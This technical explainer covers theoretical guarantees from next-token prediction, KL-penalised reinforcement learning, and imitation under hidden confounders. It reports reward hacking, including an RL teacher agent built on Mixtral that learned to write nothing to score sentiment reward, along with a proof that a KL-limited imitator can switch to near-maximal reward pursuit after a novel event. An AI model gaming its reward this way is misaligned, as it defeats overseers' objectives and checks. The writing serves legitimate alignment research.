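A bound on every possible payoff over a whole document may be stronger than necessary. Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, ask instead whether a program of limited size could tell the model's next k tokens from the data's. Such a program, which they call a next-k-token distinguisher, reads a prefix and the k tokens after it and outputs 0 or 1. For example, it could output 1 if a line of arithmetic is wrong.

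To score this test, we let the model continue a document from the data, starting at some position. The test's advantage is the difference between the probability that it outputs 1 on the model's continuation and the probability that it outputs 1 on the document's own continuation, averaged over all documents and positions. If the advantage is zero, the test cannot tell the two apart.

In the earlier example of the coin flip and the comma, a test can output 1 when the third token differs from the first. These tokens never differ in the data, but they differ half the time under a model that reads only the previous token. The test can't detect any difference at the other two positions, so its advantage averaged over the three positions is one sixth.

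A small KL limits every such test, whatever its size:

advantage ≤ √(k · KL(P‖Q) / (2H))

Since KL/H is the average excess loss per token, this bound depends on the length of the window, not the document. At 0.001 nats per token, no test can have an advantage above 7 percentage points if it uses 10 tokens, or above 22 if it uses 100. The same loss gives almost no guarantee about a complete document of 10,000 tokens.

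### Why minimising the loss defeats small tests

The main theorem of Cao and Vempala concerns recurrent neural networks (RNNs), which read text one token at a time and carry information forward in the values of their nodes. For any window length k, test size ℓ and threshold α, training an RNN of suitable size to the lowest possible log-loss gives a model against which no RNN test of size at most ℓ and limited running time has an advantage above α. The theorem does not assume a small KL. For a fixed vocabulary, the required number of nodes is of order k²(ℓ + k)/α⁴, regardless of document length.

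The theorem holds for any distribution over documents of a fixed length with a finite vocabulary. The class of RNNs need not contain that distribution, so the result covers misspecification without comparing the trained model to a best candidate. The theorem assumes that training finds the exact minimum of the expected loss. Real training uses a finite sample and may stop at a worse solution, and the paper leaves open how much data is needed.

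The proof shows that any successful test can be used to improve the model. Suppose a test outputs 1 on 10% of the model's windows and on none of the windows from the data. We can multiply the model's probability for each flagged window by exp(−0.1), then rescale so the probabilities sum to one. The flagged windows' total probability falls to 9.1%, and the data's windows become slightly more likely, so the log-loss falls by 0.0096 nats per window. In general, a test with advantage α allows a reduction of at least α²/4 per window, or α²/(4k) per token. Because windows overlap, the proof applies the change only at every k-th starting position, using the set of positions where the test does best.

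An RNN only slightly larger than the original can make this correction. So if the best RNN of the next size up lowers the loss by less than α²/(4k) per token, no test within the limits, known or unknown, can have an advantage above α.

The loss starts no higher than the logarithm of the vocabulary size and cannot fall below zero, so it can drop by this amount only a limited number of times. If developers pick the starting size at random from a wide enough range, they have at least a 90% chance of needing to train only two sizes.

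However, for a two-token vocabulary, windows of 10 tokens, tests of up to 1,000 nodes and a threshold of 0.1, the procedure starts with an RNN of between 130 billion and 16 trillion nodes. Running time is a much bigger obstacle. To rescale the probabilities, the corrected model has to go through every possible continuation of k tokens, and each further correction multiplies the time again. The time limit here is at least 10^13,600 steps per token. The theorem explains why lower loss should make short stretches of text harder to tell from the data, but it does not show that a practical model reaches the guarantee.

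### Errors that these tests miss

A model can do well on Cao and Vempala's tests and still accumulate errors when it writes by itself, because every test begins from a prefix taken from the data. Cao and Vempala present their result as an answer to the accumulation of errors because the model's size does not depend on the document's length. Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance of going wrong at each token and never recovers. Starting from a clean prefix, a window of 10 tokens contains an error about 1% of the time, so no test with k = 10 has an advantage above 0.01. When the model writes 10,000 tokens by itself, only 0.0045% of its documents are free of errors.

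Averaging over positions also hides isolated failures. If a 10,000-token document depends on one token that the model always gets wrong, only 10 windows of length 10 contain that token, so the advantage is at most 0.001. In the example with models a and b, the same averaging reduces the largest advantage to about 0.00010 for model a and 0.00014 for model b, so both would pass a test with any reasonable threshold.

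The tests are stronger in one respect because they can read the whole prefix. A test can check whether the next sentence contradicts something on the first page, if a small RNN can remember the relevant fact. This is the sense in which the benefits in the paper's title are long-range.

### When no efficient model can pass

The exponential running time is unavoidable for some data if factoring is hard. For the earlier example of a number followed by its prime factors, Cao and Vempala prove that any efficient autoregressive model is at least 0.99 from the data in total variation distance once the numbers are long enough. Yet a small program can check such a document by multiplying the factors.

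The KL is then at least 3.9 nats, by Bretagnolle and Huber's inequality. This minimum applies to every class of efficient models, so the guarantee of Xu and colleagues cannot give a useful limit on payoffs here, however much data there is.

Arnon and colleagues extend the problem to any one-way function, which is easy to compute but hard to invert. A document that gives the function's output before its random input is hard to write from left to right. An example is a page that lists the hash of a randomly chosen password before the password, if the hash is one-way. The paper's criterion for which data an efficient generator can match does not depend on the training method, so a better loss function would not help.

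A little private memory does not help much either. They prove that a generator without memory can approximate one that carries k private bits between tokens if it is about 2^k times larger. Ten bits of memory therefore reduce the required size by at most a factor of about 1,000. With 256 bits the factor is about 10^77, so the theorem no longer sets a practical limit. A generator with that much memory could, for instance, store the secret seed of a pseudorandom generator.

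The order of writing also matters. A generator that can insert tokens anywhere could write the primes first and then put their product in front of them, without private memory.

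## New prompts, other decoding rules and later reinforcement learning

The guarantees so far assume training-like prompts and plain sampling, but deployed systems seldom have both. Users write their own prompts, developers often choose a decoding rule that favours likely tokens, and most models go through reinforcement learning after next-token training. A few lines of algebra show how much a sequence-level KL bound of ε still guarantees after each change.

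### Prompts that are rare in training

Write KL(s) for the KL between the data's replies and the model's replies to a prompt s. Over training prompts, its average is at most ε. No KL(s) is negative, so the prompts in any group contribute at most ε to that average. A group that makes up a share p of training prompts contributes p times its own average, so

average KL within the group ≤ ε / p

With ε = 0.01, this gives:

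| Share of training prompts | Limit on average KL | Limit on replies that the data never contain |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.01 nats | 1.0% |
| 10% | 0.1 nats | 9.5% |
| 1% | 1 nat | 63% |
| 0.1% | 10 nats | 99.995% |
| One in a million | 10,000 nats | none in practice |

A model reaches these limits only if it matches the data on every other prompt. The model may well generalise to rare prompts, but a small ε is not evidence that it does.

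The same argument covers a new distribution of prompts. If every prompt is at most M times as likely in use as in training, then

average KL in use ≤ M · ε

For long prompts, M can be very large even if users write almost like the training data. If each token of a user's prompt is up to 1.1 times as likely as in the data, a 100-token prompt can be 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 13,800, times as likely, and at ε = 0.01 the bound is about 138 nats. A prompt that never occurs in training makes M infinite.

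Partial overlap between the prompts in training and those in use still gives a useful bound. Suppose 99% of the prompts in use are at most twice as likely as in training and the other 1% are new. The familiar prompts lead to replies absent from the data at most 2% of the time, so such replies make up at most 3% of the total, even if every new prompt leads to one.

### Conversations and tools

In a conversation, the user writes part of the prefix. An agent with tools also reads search results, error messages and web pages. If all of these respond to the text so far as they did in the record, their probabilities cancel from the KL, as the environment's did in robotics, and ε covers the whole conversation. (The cancellation also requires that they depend on nothing outside the record, an assumption that the next section drops.)

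Now suppose each message from outside is up to m times as likely as in the record, given the same history. After T messages, a history can be m^T times as likely, so the limit rises from ε to m^T · ε. With m = 2, T = 10 and ε = 0.01 nats, the new limit is 10.2 nats. If a tool changes its output format, some messages can become more than m times as likely, however large m is. The same can happen if an attacker writes a web page for the agent to read, and the attacker can try to produce the history on which the model does worst.

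### Greedy decoding and its relatives

Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time and a model assigns heads exactly this probability at every flip, so its KL is zero. 100 flips of the coin contain 60 heads on average, but greedy decoding produces 100 heads, a sequence with probability 6.5 × 10⁻²³ under the data distribution.

Sampling at a low temperature is a softer version of greedy decoding. It raises each token's probability to the power 1/temperature and rescales. For a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, a perfect model then writes heads 69% of the time at a temperature of 0.5, and 98% at 0.1. At 0.5, the KL between the data and the output is 1.9 nats over 100 flips.

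A perfect model at least stays within the data's support under these rules, but an imperfect one can leave it every time. Suppose the data contain a thousand different opening tokens, all equally likely. The model gives 0.2% to an opening token that never occurs in the data and divides the rest equally among the real ones. Its KL is −log 0.998, or 0.002 nats. Under plain sampling, one text in 500 begins with the token that never occurs. Under greedy decoding, every text begins with it, because each real opening token has a probability just below 0.1%.

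Greedy decoding is much safer when the demonstrator always gives the same reply to a prompt. If KL(s) is below log 2, the model gives that reply a probability above one half. Each of its tokens then also has a probability above one half, so greedy decoding reproduces the reply exactly. With ε = 0.01, at most 1.4% of prompts can have a KL of log 2 or more.

Nucleus sampling, or top-p, keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least some threshold, such as 95%, and rescales those probabilities to sum to 1. With a 95% threshold, each token's probability grows by a factor of at most 1/0.95, so a 100-token text becomes at most 169 times as likely. For 1,000 tokens the bound is about 2 × 10²², which is too large to be useful.

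Best-of-N sampling draws N replies and returns the one scored highest by a reward model, a network trained to score replies. An event with probability q in a single reply appears in at least one of the N with probability 1 − (1 − q)^N, which is at most Nq. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes a failure in which the reward model is accurate only on typical replies and gives the top score to an atypical reply that it overrates. If 1% of replies are overrated enough to outscore all the rest, best-of-100 returns one of them 63% of the time.

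### What a KL penalty charges for a new behaviour

Reinforcement learning changes the model's probabilities themselves. In the standard form, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out, developers adjust a new model π to maximise

E_π[reward] − β · KL(π‖Q)

Here Q is the model before this stage, and β is the strength of the penalty. Developers have often already fine-tuned Q on example replies, which is also log-loss training, so the same reasoning applies. The penalty discourages π from exploiting errors in the reward. It averages over π's own outputs, whereas KL(P‖Q) averages over the data.

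Let q be the probability that Q gives to some event. The cheapest way to make the event certain is to drop every text in which it does not happen and keep Q's relative probabilities among the rest. Each remaining text becomes 1/q times as likely. The log-ratio is therefore log(1/q) for everything π writes, and

KL(π‖Q) = log(1/q)

No other π gives the event the same probability with a smaller KL, because merging outcomes cannot increase the KL. Making an event certain takes 4.6 nats if its probability starts at 1%, and only 13.8 nats if it starts at one in a million. A KL of 0.1 nats is enough to raise a 1% probability to 8%, and 1 nat is enough to raise it to 36%.

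Removing a behaviour costs −log(1 − q). If one text in a thousand admits ignorance, π can stop admitting it altogether for 0.001 nats.

The reward and β determine how much of this π does. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, start from the known optimum,

π(x) = Q(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z

where r(x) is the reward and Z makes the probabilities sum to one. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets this as Bayes' rule, with Q as the prior and exp(r/β) as the likelihood.

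If a text earns one point when the event happens and none otherwise, the optimal policy multiplies the event's odds by exp(1/β). A 1% probability rises to 7% at β = 0.5, to 60% at β = 0.2 and to 99.6% at β = 0.1. If the event loses a point instead, the probability falls to about one in 2.2 million at β = 0.1. It never reaches zero, and *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) notes that reducing it below the optimum lowers the average return after the KL penalty is included.

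Monteiro Paes and colleagues show that the reward gained at the optimum is exactly β · [KL(Q‖π) + KL(π‖Q)], and that it can be estimated from samples of Q alone. The estimate converges, but it can need a very large sample if an exploit is rare. Suppose one reply in a million from Q earns a point and the others earn none. At β = 0.05, the optimum gives that reply a probability of 99.8%, but a sample of 10,000 replies from Q has only a 1% chance of including it.

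On a safety task and a summarisation task, Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that best-of-N came close to the theoretical reward for a given KL, while two common reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and GRPO, fell well short. The KL of log(1/q) is therefore a minimum, and actual training may require more.

### Why the two bounds do not add up

Suppose next-token training reaches KL(P‖Q) = ε = 0.01 nats, but the trained model Q gives 1% probability to an event that never occurs in the data, about the most the bound allows. Reinforcement learning can then produce a model π that makes the event certain, with KL(π‖Q) = 4.6 nats. Although both of these divergences are finite, KL(π‖P) is infinite because the event has probability zero under P.

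*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) proves that KL(π‖P) can be infinite however small KL(P‖Q) and KL(π‖Q) are. The proof needs only one binary choice. Suppose the demonstrator P never takes some action, and Q and π both take it with probability 0.5%. Then KL(P‖Q) is 0.005 nats and KL(π‖Q) is zero, but KL(π‖P) is infinite.

The base model Q is the second argument in both of the small KLs. Each is small as long as Q gives enough probability to whatever the other distribution produces, so a Q that rules out very little can be close to both the demonstrator and a harmful policy. In the 0.5% example this does little damage, because π still behaves like the demonstrator 99.5% of the time. The problem becomes serious when the KL budget is larger and the reward favours the unwanted event.

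### The theorem of Cohen and colleagues

Cohen and colleagues ask to what extent such a policy is possible when the base policy is an ideal imitator. They use Solomonoff induction, which treats every computable way of predicting the next step as a candidate demonstrator. A program of ℓ bits starts with a weight of 2^(−ℓ), Bayes' rule updates the weights as the record grows, and the imitator predicts with the weighted average of all the programs' predictions.

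This model is excellent by the standards of the earlier theorems. The imitator's probability for any sequence is at least the demonstrator's initial weight times the demonstrator's probability for that sequence. If the demonstrator's program has 1,000 bits, KL(P‖Q) is therefore at most 693 nats however long the record is, and the average per step goes to zero as the record grows. The class contains the demonstrator, so what follows does not depend on misspecification.

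The proof applies the same inequality to a policy nobody wants. Take any program in the mixture and add a switch. Until some event E first happens, the new program behaves exactly like the old one, and afterwards it pursues the highest value of a given utility function. Let the switch take Δ bits of extra code. As long as E has never happened, both programs have made identical predictions, so no amount of data separates them, and the new one keeps at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the old. Once E happens, at least a share 2^(−Δ) of the imitator's probability belongs to programs that now maximise utility. An agent that does the same stays within Δ · log 2 nats of the imitator for the rest of its life. (The theorem as printed has Δ / log 2, which is looser but also true.)

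Δ is the length of the shortest program that describes the utility function, the event and one number used in the search for a good policy, plus a small constant. It does not depend on how long the agent acts or how safely the demonstrator behaved. If Δ is 100 bits, the agent's total KL penalty is at most 69 nats, which averages to 0.00007 nats per action over a million actions.

The event can be almost anything that is simple to describe and has never happened before. More training data rules out some of these events, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest one that has still not happened grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. It eventually grows more slowly than log log t, for example. More data therefore hardly raises the KL budget that would keep the agent from near-maximal reward.

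The constraint bounds the KL for the worst sequence of observations the environment could produce. It therefore already covers every user and every web page, but the failure still occurs.

Limiting total variation distance instead of KL would be worse. Under a 1% limit, the agent can move 1% of its probability onto whatever has the highest reward, even something the demonstrator never does, and even if the imitation is perfect. If the agent's KL to a perfect imitation is finite, the agent at least can't do anything the demonstrator never does.

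The theorem implies a safety problem under two assumptions. The first is that obtaining near-maximal reward is harmful, which Cohen and colleagues support with earlier work on agents that optimise an incomplete objective. The second is that the agent is capable enough to find the policy, since the theorem proves only that the policy exists. Also, no computer can run Solomonoff induction, and a trained network may assign more or less probability to simple new behaviours than Solomonoff induction does.

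### An agent that learned to say nothing

To see whether the mechanism appears in a real model, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent on top of Mixtral-8x7B, a base model from 2023. The agent plays a teacher in a written conversation, and the unmodified Mixtral plays the student. After each student reply, a sentiment classifier gives the agent a reward between 0 and 1 for how positive the reply sounds. An episode ends at 256 tokens.

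The usual fixed KL penalty per token was hard to tune, because either it failed to restrain the agent once the agent found a high-reward strategy, or the agent never learned anything. Cohen and colleagues instead built a network whose total KL to Mixtral over the episode cannot exceed a set limit, either 10 or 20 nats.

With a KL limit of 20 nats, the agent used much of its allowance early to establish a pattern in which the teacher writes nothing. The student then writes nothing either, and an empty reply counts as neutral and scores 0.5. Once the pattern was in the transcript, Mixtral itself predicted more of it, so continuing it added almost no KL. The agent also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more replies. With a limit of 10 nats, it produced the silent pattern only some of the time.

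When GPT-3.5-turbo compared pairs of transcripts, it chose the base model's teacher over the 20-nat agent 88.7% of the time and over the 10-nat agent 84.7%. It chose the 10-nat agent over the 20-nat agent 82.3% of the time.

Cohen and colleagues infer that the agent is further from the data than from Mixtral. For an agent with a budget of 10 nats to go silent in every episode, the base probability of silence must be at least e⁻¹⁰, or one in 22,026, and they doubt that silence is that common in real teaching conversations. Nobody measured its frequency in the data, however, and if the agent went silent in only half of the episodes, the base probability could be as low as one in two billion. The inference is therefore weaker for the 10-nat agent than the figure of 22,026 suggests.

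The experiment clearly shows that a total KL budget can allow a lasting change in behaviour. With longer episodes and the same budget, empty replies were about as frequent at 10 nats and more frequent at 20, even though the KL per token was lower. Silence is simple for reasons specific to that behaviour, so the experiment does not show that reward-maximising policies are simple in general, as Cohen and colleagues acknowledge.

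### Pessimism about the demonstrator or about the reward

Cohen and colleagues propose a different base policy, a pessimistic imitator. It keeps only the programs that remain plausible given the record, and assigns each action the lowest probability that any of these programs assigns it. If the programs disagree, these probabilities add up to less than one, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks a human for help.

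If the true demonstrator P is among the plausible programs, the imitator's probability for any action is at most the demonstrator's. That probability is in the denominator of the log-ratio, so KL(π‖imitator) ≥ KL(π‖P) for any policy π. Any policy within b nats of the imitator is therefore within b nats of the demonstrator. The demonstrator stays among the plausible programs with probability at least 1 − δ if the cut-off for plausibility is below δ times the demonstrator's initial weight. For a program of 1,000 bits and δ = 1%, the cut-off has to be below about 10⁻³⁰³, so the imitator has to keep a very large number of programs in consideration. Its requests for help become rare over time, but nobody has a practical approximation of the method.

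Cohen and colleagues published the paper at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence in 2025. In the LessWrong thread *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, one commenter objects that the plan works only until people want an AI to do something they could not do themselves. Another argues that reward covers more than behaviour does, since people can recognise a won chess game or a cure for malaria even if they would never have made the intermediate moves. Cohen and colleagues concede much of this and claim only "non-catastrophic, decently-superhuman performance" for their method. A third comment compares the silent teacher to adversarial images, where a small change to the input causes a large error, and suggests penalising text that looks abnormal when summarised, as well as token by token.

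Developers can also build pessimism into the reward model by training it to avoid overrating replies. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) does this and then drops the KL penalty. The resulting policy had a large KL from the base model but performed well, and better than it did with the penalty. With an ordinary reward model, the penalty helped a great deal. A large KL therefore does not prove that a policy behaves badly. It removes a guarantee that came from the base model, but a trustworthy reward can replace that guarantee.

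The penalty's benefit with an ordinary reward varies between experiments. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that the gap between π's reward under a flawed reward model and its reward under a correct one can widen as the flawed model's errors grow and as β shrinks. But *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) varied the penalty weight from 0.001 to 0.1 while training Llama-3.1-8B against a smaller judge model, and evaluation with a stronger judge showed similar reward hacking at every setting. Cohen and colleagues' argument would explain this result if the exploit was already fairly likely under the base model, which the experiment did not measure.

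### KL per token and KL per reply

The chain rule also applies to KL(π‖Q), with prefixes sampled from π. A total of 20 nats over 256 tokens averages less than 0.08 nats per token, so a large total can look harmless as an average. For this reason, *TeamTR* (2026), which studies systems of several language models that send each other messages, distinguishes the sum over a message from the average per token.

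Training code can add up the right KL terms and still omit part of the penalty's gradient. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) describes the common practice of computing a loss for the KL at each token and following the sum of the gradients. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) compares this with the gradient of the whole-reply KL. The token-level gradient accounts only for the divergence at each token, while the whole-reply gradient also accounts for how that token affects divergence later in the reply.

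Suppose both models choose A or B with equal probability as the first token. After A they agree, and after B the KL between them is 5 nats, so the KL of the whole reply is 2.5 nats. If π chose B only 10% of the time, the KL would be 0.37 nats at the first token and an average of 0.5 nats afterwards, for a total of 0.87 nats. The token-level gradient does not push π towards this lower total, because the two models already match at the first token.

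Length causes a further problem when the KL is between two versions of the model in training. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies the gap between the policy that generates replies and the policy that the algorithm updates. The two differ because inference software rounds numbers differently from training software, because tiny numerical differences can send a token to another part of the network, and because the generating copy may be several updates old. The algorithm uses the generating policy's replies to estimate how much an update will improve the updated policy, and the estimate is off because the updated policy reaches different prefixes.

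The classical bound on this error grows with the square of the length. At each position, it multiplies the effect of changing one token by how far the prefixes have already drifted, which grows in proportion to the position. For rewards between 0 and 1, if the KL is at most 0.0001 nats at every prefix and a reply has 4,096 tokens, the bound is 1,677.

Li and colleagues apply Pinsker's inequality to the whole prefix, so that the drift grows only with the square root of the position. This lowers the bound to 35. The bound falls to 4.1 if the sequence-level KL is also at most 0.01 nats and the total variation distance is at most 0.05 over the reply and 0.005 at any token. An error of 4.1 is still four times the largest possible reward, although Li and colleagues call the guarantee non-vacuous. At this length, the Pinsker version alone would fall below 1 only if the KL at every prefix were under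 three millionths of a nat.

All of these bounds depend on the worst prefix, which a small sequence-level KL does not control if that prefix is rare.

Li and colleagues' algorithm, Trust Region Masking, therefore checks every token of a sampled reply and discards the whole reply from the update if the KL at any token exceeds a threshold. It checks only the prefixes that occur in sampled replies. According to Li and colleagues, if the KL stays within the threshold at every reachable prefix, the algorithm discards nothing and the bound applies, but if the KL exceeds it at any reachable prefix, the bound is invalid even when few replies are discarded. In that case, masking serves as a test of the assumption and keeps extreme updates out of training. They also prove a bound without this assumption, but it subtracts the share of discarded replies from the guaranteed improvement. At their recommended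 minimum acceptance rate of 70%, this subtraction alone can lower the guarantee by 0.3 on a scale of 0 to 1.

In experiments with Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics problems, masking kept training stable, while PPO's standard clipping of single tokens made the mismatch worse. The threshold on the worst token was 0.05 nats, 500 times the value in the numerical example, so the result supports masking as a practical tool but does not support the bound. Masking also discards long replies more often. If each token has a 1 in 10,000 chance of exceeding the threshold, independently of the others, the algorithm discards 34% of replies with 4,096 tokens and 1% of those with 100.

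*Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes CPPO, which instead sets stricter limits on early tokens. A change near the start of a reply affects everything after it, so a threshold that suits the last token is too loose for the first. CPPO also limits the total divergence accumulated over the prefix.

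## Demonstrators who knew something the model cannot see

A bound on the sequence-level KL applies to a whole conversation only if the messages from users and tools depend on nothing outside the record. That assumption fails when a hidden confounder, a fact missing from the record, influences both what the demonstrator does and what happens next. For example, a hospital's records may contain a treatment and the patient's recovery but not how pale the patient looked, which the doctor saw when choosing the treatment. A model can match these records exactly, with a KL of zero, and still choose badly for a real patient.

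### A hidden bit

Suppose a hidden bit is 0 or 1 with equal probability. In each round, the demonstrator, who knows the bit, picks 0 or 1 and matches the bit 90% of the time. An observation then shows the true bit with probability 60%. The record contains the picks and observations but not the bit itself.

A model that fits this record perfectly makes its first pick at random, because half of all recordings begin with 1. Say it picks 1 and then observes 0. Its training gives it the probability that the demonstrator would pick 1 after this history, which follows from Bayes' rule:

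if the bit is 1: 0.5 · 0.9 · 0.4 = 0.18

if the bit is 0: 0.5 · 0.1 · 0.6 = 0.03

The bit is therefore 1 in 86% of the recordings that begin this way (0.18/0.21), and the demonstrator's next pick in these recordings is 1 with probability 0.86 · 0.9 + 0.14 · 0.1 ≈ 0.79. The model picks 1 with the same probability.

This figure is correct for recordings but wrong when the model made the first pick itself. A demonstrator's pick is strong evidence about the bit because the demonstrator knew it, but the model picked at random without knowing the bit, so its pick is no evidence. Without the factors 0.9 and 0.1 for the first pick, the bit is 1 with probability 0.4, and the probability of picking 1 again should be 0.4 · 0.9 + 0.6 · 0.1, or 0.42.

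Conditioning on the first pick as an observed event gives 0.79, while intervening to set the pick from outside, regardless of the bit, gives 0.42. Researchers in causal inference write do(a) for an action a set in this way.

More observations don't fix the problem. Each pick changes the model's odds on the bit by a factor of 9 and each observation by a factor of 1.5, so it takes six contrary observations to outweigh one pick. But the model makes a new pick before every observation. In the long run it settles on one value, which is wrong about 48% of the time. Its picks then match the bit in about 51% of rounds overall, compared with 90% for the demonstrator. A model that treated its own picks as interventions would eventually identify the bit and match the demonstrator.

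### When a real environment supplies the observations

The same model doesn't have this problem when it also writes the observations, as in a story about someone playing this game. After picking 1, it writes an observation of 1 with probability 0.9 · 0.6 + 0.1 · 0.4 = 0.58, as in the record. Later observations in the story tend to agree with the early picks, so continuing with 1 after one contrary observation is reasonable. The story can't contradict the bit because no bit exists outside the text, and the finished stories have the same distribution as the recordings.

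In a real environment, the hidden bit is fixed before the model picks anything. The first observation agrees with the model's pick 50% of the time, compared with 58% for the demonstrator's pick. In an earlier section, the environment's factors cancelled from the KL because the environment responded to a given history in the same way whoever was acting. Here they don't cancel, because its response to the same recorded history depends on who made the pick.

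The picks almost never contradict the majority of the observations in a long recording, but they do so about 48% of the time in deployment. If the KL bound applied, a KL of zero would rule this out. More data or a larger model class can't help, since the model already fits the record exactly. A longer context window can't help either, since it only adds facts that are in the record but outside the current window.

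### Self-delusion in sequence models

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) calls this failure self-delusion. Its smallest example has two boxes, one with a prize and one with a frog. The demonstrator learns which box holds the prize and opens it, so every opened box in the record contains a prize. A model trained on this record opens a box at random and then predicts a prize with certainty, although the real chance is one half.

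The correct prediction depends on whether the prize's location determined which box the demonstrator opened, or the other way round, and the record would look the same in either case. If someone put the prize in whichever box the demonstrator had opened, it would be right to predict that the opened box is certain to contain it.

Ortega and colleagues also simulated a choice among five slot-machine arms. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The demonstrator pulls the best arm 60% of the time and each other arm 10%. An imitator that conditioned on its own pulls settled on a wrong arm in two of three twenty-round runs. In three runs, an imitator that treated its pulls as interventions tried more arms and was mostly pulling the best one by the end.

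The first imitator kept repeating itself because a losing pull doubles the odds it assigns to that arm being the best, relative to any other arm. The pull itself multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.1, or 6, and the lack of a payout divides them by only 3.

In a conversation, the user's words are observations and the model's words are actions. The hidden variable can be anything the writers of the training text knew that the model does not, such as their intentions. Ortega and colleagues imagine a fast-food assistant that keeps announcing cheeseburgers after the customer has twice said the menu has tacos. They expect the effect to be small if the observations reveal most of what is hidden, but it can be large if the observations are ambiguous and the model cannot gather more information.

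### Labels from a demonstrator who still knows

The proposed remedy is counterfactual teaching. During training, the model samples its own action and continues from it. The demonstrator, who can see the hidden variable, then says what they would have done at that point, and the model's log-loss is computed on that answer.

In the hidden-bit game, after the model has picked 1 at random and observed 0, the bit is 1 in 40% of cases. The demonstrator therefore answers 1 in 42% of cases, and log-loss trains the model towards this correct figure without anyone calculating it. The procedure resembles DAgger but is needed for a different reason. If there were no hidden variable, a model that predicted the demonstrator perfectly would not need DAgger, but here the bias remains however good the predictions are.

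Counterfactual teaching needs a live demonstrator because, if the model picks 1 where a recorded demonstrator picked 0, the rest of that recording no longer applies. Switching to another recording that begins with 1 doesn't work either, because the bit is 1 in most of those recordings. Of the recordings that begin with a pick of 1 and an observation of 0, 79% continue with 1, and collecting more recordings doesn't change that.

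Marking which speaker wrote each token is also not enough. If a person wrote the assistant's turns in the training conversations, the words marked as the assistant's still reflect what that person knew. Ortega and colleagues conclude that the model has to learn each token in two forms, as an observation and as an intervention. Three binary tokens then have 64 possible histories instead of 8. They say that learning an adaptive policy from recordings alone is an open problem and requires assumptions about the hidden variables.

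### A test on a small transformer

*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski et al., 2024) gives an example closer to everyday use. A model is asked about a research paper, has no confident prediction of who wrote it, and outputs "Maxwell". People in the training data who named an author usually had a reason to, so once the name is in the text, the model continues as if Maxwell were the author.

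One experiment tested the mechanism on a small three-layer transformer that had to open a padlock by flipping 15 switches. Ten switches had the same correct setting in every game, and the correct settings of the other five were random. The demonstrators knew all 15 settings, so their recordings always ended with an open lock. The transformer could learn the ten fixed settings but had to guess the other five, and after guessing, it still predicted that the lock would open.

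Douglas and colleagues measured this error as the KL between the true probability that the lock was open and the model's prediction. They then trained the model on its own attempts, with the failed ones labelled as failures. The model no longer predicted success after every guess, and the error fell from 1.39 to 0.18 nats. It still lacked the code, so the rate of correct solutions barely changed, from 16.3% to 17.1%.

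This remedy needs no demonstrator, but it does need feedback from the environment about what happened. Ortega and colleagues warn that if developers add a model's text to the training data without checking it, training will reinforce the model's false inferences. A thousand unchecked documents that name Maxwell would make the guess look better supported.

Douglas and colleagues describe a related error about future actions. Developers can turn a predictor into an agent by asking it for the actions that accompany success. In their example, a player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win, a heart in the first round wins half the time whatever follows, and everything else loses. The training data come from players who choose at random. Two thirds of the winners began with a heart, because a random player who begins with a diamond chooses diamonds in both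 remaining rounds only a quarter of the time. The agent imitates these winners, so it also begins with a heart two thirds of the time, even though it always chooses two more diamonds and wins when it begins with a diamond.

Retraining on the agent's own wins corrects this. The share of games that begin with a diamond rises from 1/3 to 1/2, then 2/3, then 4/5, and approaches 1. Douglas and colleagues prove that such retraining leads to an optimal policy in any finite problem of this kind if the initial policy gives every action nonzero probability. In tic-tac-toe against random opponents, two rounds of retraining raised the first player's average score from 0.71 to 0.83. Douglas and colleagues left tests on full-scale language models to future work.

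### Causal confusion

A model can also go wrong when the record contains everything the demonstrator used, because the record includes extra information as well. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a car whose dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes. In the recordings, the light predicts braking almost perfectly, so a model that sees the dashboard can learn to brake when the light is on. That rule is useless on the road because the light comes on only after someone brakes. If the model sees only the view through the windscreen, it has to learn when to brake from the pedestrians.

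To test this, they trained pairs of networks with the same architecture on the same demonstrations. The tasks were two standard control problems, MountainCar and Hopper, and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. One network in each pair also received the demonstrator's previous action, which in the games was a number drawn on the screen. All the networks had nearly zero error on held-out recordings, but those with the extra information needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as their counterparts, or never did. In Pong, the network with the extra information had lower held-out loss but also a lower score.

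de Haan and colleagues found the same pattern in driving results that Wang and colleagues had published for a realistic video game:

| | With the car's past positions | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out prediction score (lower is better) | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Distance | 145 | 269 |
| Interventions | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| Collisions | 6.5 | 3.4 |

The collision counts varied widely, with a spread of 5.7 around the higher average, so they are weak evidence on their own. But the other driving measures support the same conclusion.

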